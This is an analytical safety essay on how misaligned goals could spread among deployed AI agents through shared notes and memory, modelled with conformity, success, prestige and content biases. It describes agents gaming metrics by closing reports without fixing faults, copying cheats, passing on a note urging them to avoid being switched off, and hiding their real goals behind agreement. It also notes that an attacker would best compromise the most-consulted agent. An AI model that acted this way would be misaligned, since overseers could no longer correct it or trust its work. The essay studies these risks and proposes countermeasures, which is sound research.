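Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that some goals have an advantage in spreading because they give the agents that hold them a reason to pass them on, even if the goals have nothing to do with spreading. An agent that wants an outcome years from now gains from every later agent that will work towards it, whereas one that wants only to fix today's bug gains nothing if later agents share that aim. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports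 need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" for this reason.

Such effort is not a transmission bias, because it would work even if receivers copied at random. If 10% of agents hold a long-term goal and leave five notes each, while the others hold short-term goals and leave one each, the long-term goal accounts for 36% of the notes. If every newcomer then adopts the goal in a random note and leaves as many notes as that goal's earlier holders did, the long-term goal's share of agents rises from 10% to 36%, then to 74% and 93%.

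These choices would look like a bias only if plotted against the share of agents instead of the share of notes, as with the villagers who all copied the same five elders. A real bias in the receivers could cancel the senders' effort. If newcomers were only a fifth as likely to accept a note about a long-term goal as any other note, the goal would not become more common.

The evidence for the argument is thin. The agents that received only values did record goals without being told to, but the researchers had selected the agents' instructions for this result. The agents also could not achieve these goals within the session, so leaving a note was the obvious way to make progress. In the persuasion experiments, the first agent's effort came from its instructions. A direct test would give agents goals that differ only in how long they take to achieve, and count the notes they leave to measure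 the senders' effort. It would then show fresh agents equal numbers of notes about each kind of goal and use their choices to measure the receivers' bias.

### Weak selection and fresh starts

One objection is that selection among notes during use is much weaker than selection in training, which adjusts a model's weights over many rounds of reward. If training has not produced ambitious long-term goals, selection among notes is unlikely to. Notes that promote long-term goals would also go through fewer rounds of selection. In six months, a note that agents keep or discard based on each day's results goes through about 180 rounds, while a note judged by the outcome of a six-month project goes through one. On this view, careless work and cheating should spread between agents well before long-term ambitions do.

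A defender of the argument can reply that an agent that deliberately preserves a goal when passing on information does not need many rounds of selection. Agents would also think about later agents more naturally in real use, where their work has lasting effects, than in a training exercise whose results soon vanish. Mallen adds that a dangerous goal might appear only rarely, for example when an agent receives an unusually ambitious task, so testing before release could miss it.

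Another objection is that each new instance starts from the original weights. A human convert keeps a new conviction, but an agent has to be won over again in every session and may reject the goal in any of them. The agent that added a warning to the memory did reject it, and the goal did not recover. Mallen accepts that developers can nearly always reset an AI to its initial state. In the 2026 essay, Mallen also thinks such goals are quite unlikely to spread among current AIs, because they are not yet reliable, stealthy or good enough at long-term planning.

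Starting each session from the original weights offers less protection if every session reads the same memory. In five of the eight memory tests described above, the note was almost as effective after 100 fresh sessions as before them. Fresh sessions offer no protection against a trait that training has put into the weights, because every new instance starts with it.

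## Which goals each bias would favour

Researchers still have little evidence that AI agents pick up goals from one another as readily as they pick up methods. If they do, transmission biases will affect which goals become common, and the formulas for methods and opinions give a first idea of how.

Suppose a company uses a very large number of agents to handle fault reports from customers, and each agent chooses its goal again in every round. The company wants the faults fixed, and 95% of the agents start with this goal (A). The other 5% start with the goal of closing as many reports as possible, whether or not they have fixed anything (B). The strengths of the biases below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for goals.

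### One goal under five copying rules

| Copying rule | B after one round | B after ten rounds | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased copying | 5% on average | 5% on average | B drifts, with a 5% chance of reaching everyone and a 95% chance of disappearing |
| Conformist bias (D = 0.5) | 2.9% | Under 0.01% | B disappears |
| Success bias in B's favour (s = 0.2) | 6% | 25% | Everyone holds B |
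| Prestige bias (30% copy one respected holder of B, the rest copy at random) | 33.5% | 97% | Everyone holds B |
| Own leaning (5% of A-holders and 1% of B-holders switch) | 9.7% | 41% | 83% hold B |

The early rounds don't show which bias will spread B further. The agents' own leaning spreads B faster than success bias does for the first sixteen rounds, but B then stops at 83%, where the number of agents switching to B (5% of A-holders) equals the number switching back (1% of B-holders). Success bias spreads B slowly at first but continues until nobody holds A.

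The rules also differ in how much the starting share matters. The leaning would bring B to 83% even if no agent held it at first. Success bias can spread B only if some agents already hold it, and a small population can lose B by chance. If the company had only 100 agents and replaced all of them each round, B would disappear roughly one time in seven despite its advantage.

Prestige bias favours whichever goal the respected agent holds. If that agent held A, B would fall to 3.5% in the first round. If the company picked the respected agent at random, B would have a 5% chance of rising to 33.5% and a 95% chance of falling to 3.5%, which averages out at 5%. This is why prestige had no direction of its own in Acerbi and de Courson's model. The table also assumes that the respected agent keeps its goal and its following. If it lost its following after one round and everyone then copied at random,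 B would stay near 33.5% on average.

### Thresholds when biases combine

Real agents would probably have several biases at once. The simplest way to combine conformity with success is to add them:

change in B's share = p(1 − p)[0.2 + 0.5(2p − 1)]

At a 5% share, the success bias adds 0.2 to the bracket and conformity subtracts 0.45, so B declines even though its holders earn higher scores. The bracket is zero at a 30% share, so B dies out if it starts below 30% and takes over if it starts above it. Between 30% and 50%, conformity still works against B, but the success bias is stronger.

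This is the takeoff threshold described earlier for innovations, written as ½ − s/2D, and it disappears if s is at least as large as D. Henrich (2001) says instead that an innovation with such a large advantage never becomes self-sustaining. This seems to be a slip, because under the paper's equation, the innovation spreads from any starting share.

One respected agent can carry B over the threshold. Suppose that for a single round, 30% of agents copy a respected holder of B and the other 70% follow the combined rule. B rises from 5% to 32.7% of the population. Even if the respected agent then loses all its influence, B has a majority ten rounds later and 99% of the population after eighteen. If only 20% of agents copy the respected agent in that first round, B reaches 23% and then dies out. B takes over only if at least about 27% copy it.

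The agents' own leaning can also combine with conformity:

| Biases acting together | Outcome if B starts at 5% | Share that B needs to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity and success | B disappears | 30% |
| Conformity and own leaning | B settles near 13% | 39% |
| Conformity, success and own leaning | B reaches about 99% | None |

Without conformity, the leaning would bring B to 83%. With conformity, B gets stuck at 13% unless something lifts it above 39%, in which case it rises to about 98%.

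The last row matters most for safety. A higher score and a leaning together are enough to establish B against this much conformity, though neither is enough alone. The leaning keeps producing new B-holders, and the success bias slows their removal by conformity. Henrich makes a related argument that if people relied mainly on their own judgement of an innovation, beneficial innovations would always spread and there would be no takeoff threshold.

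### How published models combine them

Adding the biases is a simplification, because it assumes that the effect of popularity doesn't depend on the effect of success. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, also add the two biases. They weight them as in Henrich's equation for innovations, with α for conformity and 1 − α for the payoff gap g, which lies between −1 and 1. With α = 0.5 and g = 0.4, this gives the equation for the fault-report agents. Henrich and Boyd consider an α of 0.5 or more unrealistic for people, because nothing new could ever spread. With α = 0.2 and the same payoff gap, the threshold disappears and B takes over from any starting share. The 30% threshold therefore depends on strong conformity, which may be realistic for some AI agents, since majorities often kept them from returning to the opinion they leaned towards.

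Hong combines the biases differently. Each learner looks at several demonstrators, counts how many hold each variant, adds the payoffs it has observed and turns the total into a single probability. A learner who sees only one variant adopts it, because it has no information about the other's payoff. Suppose B pays 1.5 and A pays 1, learners see three demonstrators, and they give numbers and payoffs equal weight. Starting from 5%, Hong's formula gives these outcomes:

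| Strength of conformity (D) | Outcome for B |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 80% |
| 0.5 | Takes over completely |
| 1 | Disappears, unless it starts above 29% |

Moderate conformity helps the better variant here. Without conformity, some learners keep choosing A even after seeing that B has the higher payoff, and conformity eliminates these choices once B is in the majority. The same D of 0.5 blocked B in the additive example, but it has less effect in Hong's formula because the payoffs take up part of the total weight. Sufficiently strong conformity creates a threshold in both models, but how strong it must be differs between them, so the 30% figure should not serve as an estimate for any real system.

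### Goals that are already common

Conformity favours whatever goal most agents already pursue. In a newly launched system, this is usually the goal the developers assigned, so conformity protects it. Among the fault-report agents, conformity preserves goal A against a rival goal that earns higher scores, as long as more than 70% of agents hold A.

Some goals need very little conformity to survive. Henrich and Boyd modelled groups whose members can contribute to a common good and punish those who don't. Contributing always lowers a member's payoff by the same amount, so conformity alone can preserve it only with a weight above 50%. Punishing lowers payoffs very little when nearly everyone contributes, because there is hardly anybody to punish. In a group of 20 whose members make mistakes 1% of the time, and where punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff half as much as the punished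 member's, their formula requires a weight of only 0.5% to preserve punishment. Preserving the punishment of those who fail to punish requires about 0.1%. Punishment can then make contributing worthwhile.

The same reasoning suggests that a goal such as reporting other agents' cheating would be easy to preserve in a mostly honest population. Reporting takes time away from an agent's own work, but there is seldom anything to report when few agents cheat. Once cheating is common, reporting becomes a constant burden, and conformity also begins to favour cheating.

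Conformity erodes assigned goals when the majority has already moved away from them. It then pushes the agents that still do what the developers asked to follow the majority. It also works against repairs. If the company corrected 5% of its agents and returned them to a population that mostly held B, they would tend to drift back to B. Similarly, if the company wanted to change a legitimate goal and tried the new one on a small pilot group that still read everyone else's notes, the group would tend to return to the old goal. Isolating the pilot group or changing all the agents at once would work better.

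In the group problem-solving experiments in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, switching to the majority could also help or hurt. A single switch could create an AI group's gain from working together if the majority's answer was better, or wipe out that gain if it was worse. Researchers can score the quality of an answer independently, but there may be no such measure for a goal.

An agent that goes along with a majority may not have changed much. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented their original premise internally. If goals behave similarly, conformity could produce a population whose members state one goal but remain ready to pursue another. Agents that a majority had drawn away from their assigned goal might then return to it quickly when the majority disappears. But a population that appears to share the assigned goal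 could also contain many agents that don't.

### Goals that raise the measured score

Success bias favours goals whose holders get good results by the system's measures. The agents need not know which goal produced a result. They may copy a high-scoring agent's notes, including a sentence about what the work is for.

Success bias protects assigned goals if pursuing them is the best way to score. Suppose the company reopens reports when a customer complains and deducts points from the agent that closed them. If the deductions turn B's advantage of 0.2 into a disadvantage of 0.2, success bias alone reduces B from 5% to 4% in one round and to less than 1% after eight, even if no agent recognises B as a bad goal.

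Success bias weakens an assigned goal when agents can score better by pursuing a substitute. For example, an agent assigned to repair faults can score better by simply closing the fault reports if nobody checks the repairs. The danger is greatest for goals whose results are slow to appear or hard to measure, such as keeping software easy to maintain, because an agent that ignores maintenance can look more successful for months than one that does it.

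Hong points out that many human practices have no obvious payoff and that people can misjudge a practice's payoff. People in many societies have tried to bring rain, and copying those whose efforts were followed by rain would not have led them to a method that works. Agents could make the same mistake with goals. If a team succeeds because it has easy tasks, other agents may adopt whatever goal appears in its files.

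Goals that have no effect on the score can therefore spread by hitchhiking. For example, a file that describes an excellent way to diagnose faults may also contain a note that agents should avoid being switched off.

### Goals of capable agents

If agents defer to colleagues with a strong reputation, they may adopt those colleagues' goals as well as their methods. This differs from success bias, because the goal would spread even if it had nothing to do with the colleague's reputation. For example, agents might adopt the goals of the best programmer in a system even if that model has misunderstood what the program is for.

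Deference protects assigned goals when the respected agents hold them reliably. A developer could check one strong model's goals thoroughly and let weaker agents consult it whenever their instructions are unclear. If goal B had spread to every agent except this model, and 30% of agents copied the model each round while the rest copied at random, the assigned goal A would regain a majority in two rounds.

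The same concentration makes the system fragile. In the worked example, B also has a majority after two rounds if the respected agent holds B. An attacker who could change one agent would do best to choose the one that others consult.

In the experiments on deference, agents gave more weight to a track record than to a title when both were available, and they were slow to follow a named expert after committing to a view of their own. Goals should therefore pass most easily from a capable agent to one that has just started and has unclear instructions. An agent that has already recorded a different goal should be harder to influence. Neither prediction has been tested directly yet.

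### Goals close to the model's defaults

Content bias favours goals that the model would pursue, or write down, without influence from others. Training usually inclines a model to be helpful and avoid harm, so this bias protects assigned goals that fit these defaults. An agent that reads a note promoting something harmful may reject it or make it milder. This may be why harmful ideas generally spread less well in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

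The bias works against unusual assignments. A company might want a group of agents to argue for a position that the model finds one-sided, or to keep searching for security flaws after finding the obvious ones. If each agent takes its goal from the previous agent's summary, small changes towards the default can add up. In the example, 5% of A-holders switch each round, and in the long run only 17% hold A.

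Having every new agent read the company's original statement of the goal, instead of a predecessor's summary, prevents this accumulation. In each group, 5% may still switch to B, but the next group starts again from A, so B's share stays at 5% instead of climbing towards 83%. This works only if the original statement influences the agent more than any notes it reads afterwards.

Content bias can also favour text that reads like a model's own writing. Vaid found that agents copied cheats from other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. The two sets of cheats may have differed in quality, so this is weak evidence of a preference for familiar text. If the preference is real, a goal an agent restates in its own words may spread better than the same goal in a human's words.

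A default may be a goal that nobody would endorse. If training has left a model with a tendency to please whoever grades its work, goals such as "pass the visible checks" are close to its defaults. Both the model's leaning and a higher score would then favour B, and that combination overcame conformity in the worked example.

### Selection between teams

Now suppose that the company has 1,000 agents, split into 20 teams of 50 instead of forming one population. Agents see only their own team's work, and conformity and success combine as before. If the 50 holders of B are spread evenly, each team has two or three of them, and B dies out everywhere. If they all belong to one team, B survives there because its holders see only B.

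Conformity thus preserves differences between teams as well as agreement within them, and selection can act on those differences. Henrich and Boyd proposed in 1998 that conformity preserves differences between human groups. In their later model, a successful group's practices can spread because the group grows faster, because it defeats other groups in war, or because people in neighbouring groups copy its members, who are better off. They argue that such copying can spread a group-beneficial practice from a single group to many others under a wide range of conditions.

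AI teams have more direct equivalents. A company can shut down a poor team and replace it with an exact copy of a good one, including its instructions, files and memory. Human groups can't be copied like this, and migrants bring in foreign customs, so selection between teams could be much stronger among AI agents than among people. If each team in the example compared itself with another team every round and had a 20% chance of copying it completely if it was better, B would spread among teams at the rate in the success-bias row of the first table and reach a majority of them after about 16 rounds.

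Whether this protects the assigned goal depends on how the company judges teams. If it counts closed reports, the team that holds B wins. If it counts customers whose faults stay fixed, teams that hold A win, even though a single B-holder in any of them would outscore its colleagues. Conformity helps when the company counts lasting fixes, because it stops B from spreading inside an A team before the company compares results. This is the same sequence as in Henrich and Boyd's model of cooperation, where conformity first stabilises a practice that disadvantages the individuals who follow it, and the group's success then spreads the practice.

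Teams may differ too little for selection to have much to act on. Teams that run on the same model share its leanings, and a strong enough leaning will bring them all to the same goal. Shared files also make teams more alike, as contact does for the two villages in the earlier example. Small teams with separate files and different instructions should differ most. Researchers have not yet shown that selection between teams changes AI agents' goals, although simulated users did spread cooperative instructions from small groups that happened to contain only cooperators.

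### Links, mixed models and what agents see

The pattern of links between agents affects each bias differently. Suppose each agent sees six others, chosen at random, and 5% of the population holds goal B. About 26% of agents will see at least one holder of B, but fewer than one in 10,000 will see B held by a majority of their six. In a random network, a rare goal therefore has many chances to spread if agents can pick it up from one example, but almost none if they must first see a majority holding it.

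Clusters reverse this. If neighbours mostly see one another, a small group can form a local majority and protect a rare goal, but fewer outsiders encounter it. In Vaid's networks, 34% of agents cheated when the links were random and 26% when they were clustered. This fits the earlier finding that one visible cheat was often enough, but the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. A goal that needs majority support should instead spread more when links are clustered.

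Limited connections between agents can stop a goal from spreading, even when one agent actively promotes it. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared teams in which the promoter could message everyone with teams in which it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest. Adoption was low in the second kind of team because the ideas usually didn't spread beyond that first agent. The promoters' messages had evolved in fully connected teams, so messages designed for longer chains might do better.

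Mixing models can lower the threshold that conformity creates. If half the fault-report agents conform with D = 0.5 and the rest don't conform, the average D is 0.25, and the threshold for B falls from 30% to 10%. If only a quarter conform, the threshold disappears. A varied population would therefore abandon a majority more easily, whether that majority is good or bad.

Mixing models helps less when they share a leaning. De Marzo and colleagues compared nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that most leaned in similar directions. Models from the same family were the most alike, but the similarity also appeared between companies. A developer who adds a second company's model therefore can't assume that the two will correct each other's defaults.

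Small and large models also respond differently to dissent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave each agent seven peers and varied how many of them opposed a wrong answer. Small models conformed to the wrong answer in 28% of cases with no dissenters, 25% with two, and 3.5% with four, which put the wrong answer in the minority. Large models conformed in 7% of cases with no dissenters, and less often with each one added. A few agents that openly keep to the assigned goal may therefore be enough to keep large models on it, while small models may need to see a majority do so.

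All these outcomes depend on how common each goal looks to agents, and a minority can make its goal look more common by writing more. In the additive example, the 5% who hold B would produce more than 30% of the visible notes if each wrote nine times as many as each holder of A. Conformity and success bias would then spread B to the whole population. Showing only one entry per agent removes this advantage, provided that one agent can't pose as several.

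The format of the display also matters. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the majority-following experiments with lists of different lengths. When three quarters of a list favoured one side, agents always chose that side, regardless of the list's length. They were worse at detecting narrow majorities in long lists, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of tallying a list. A dashboard showing exact totals would remove this difficulty, so it could strengthen conformity in large populations when opinion is almost evenly divided.
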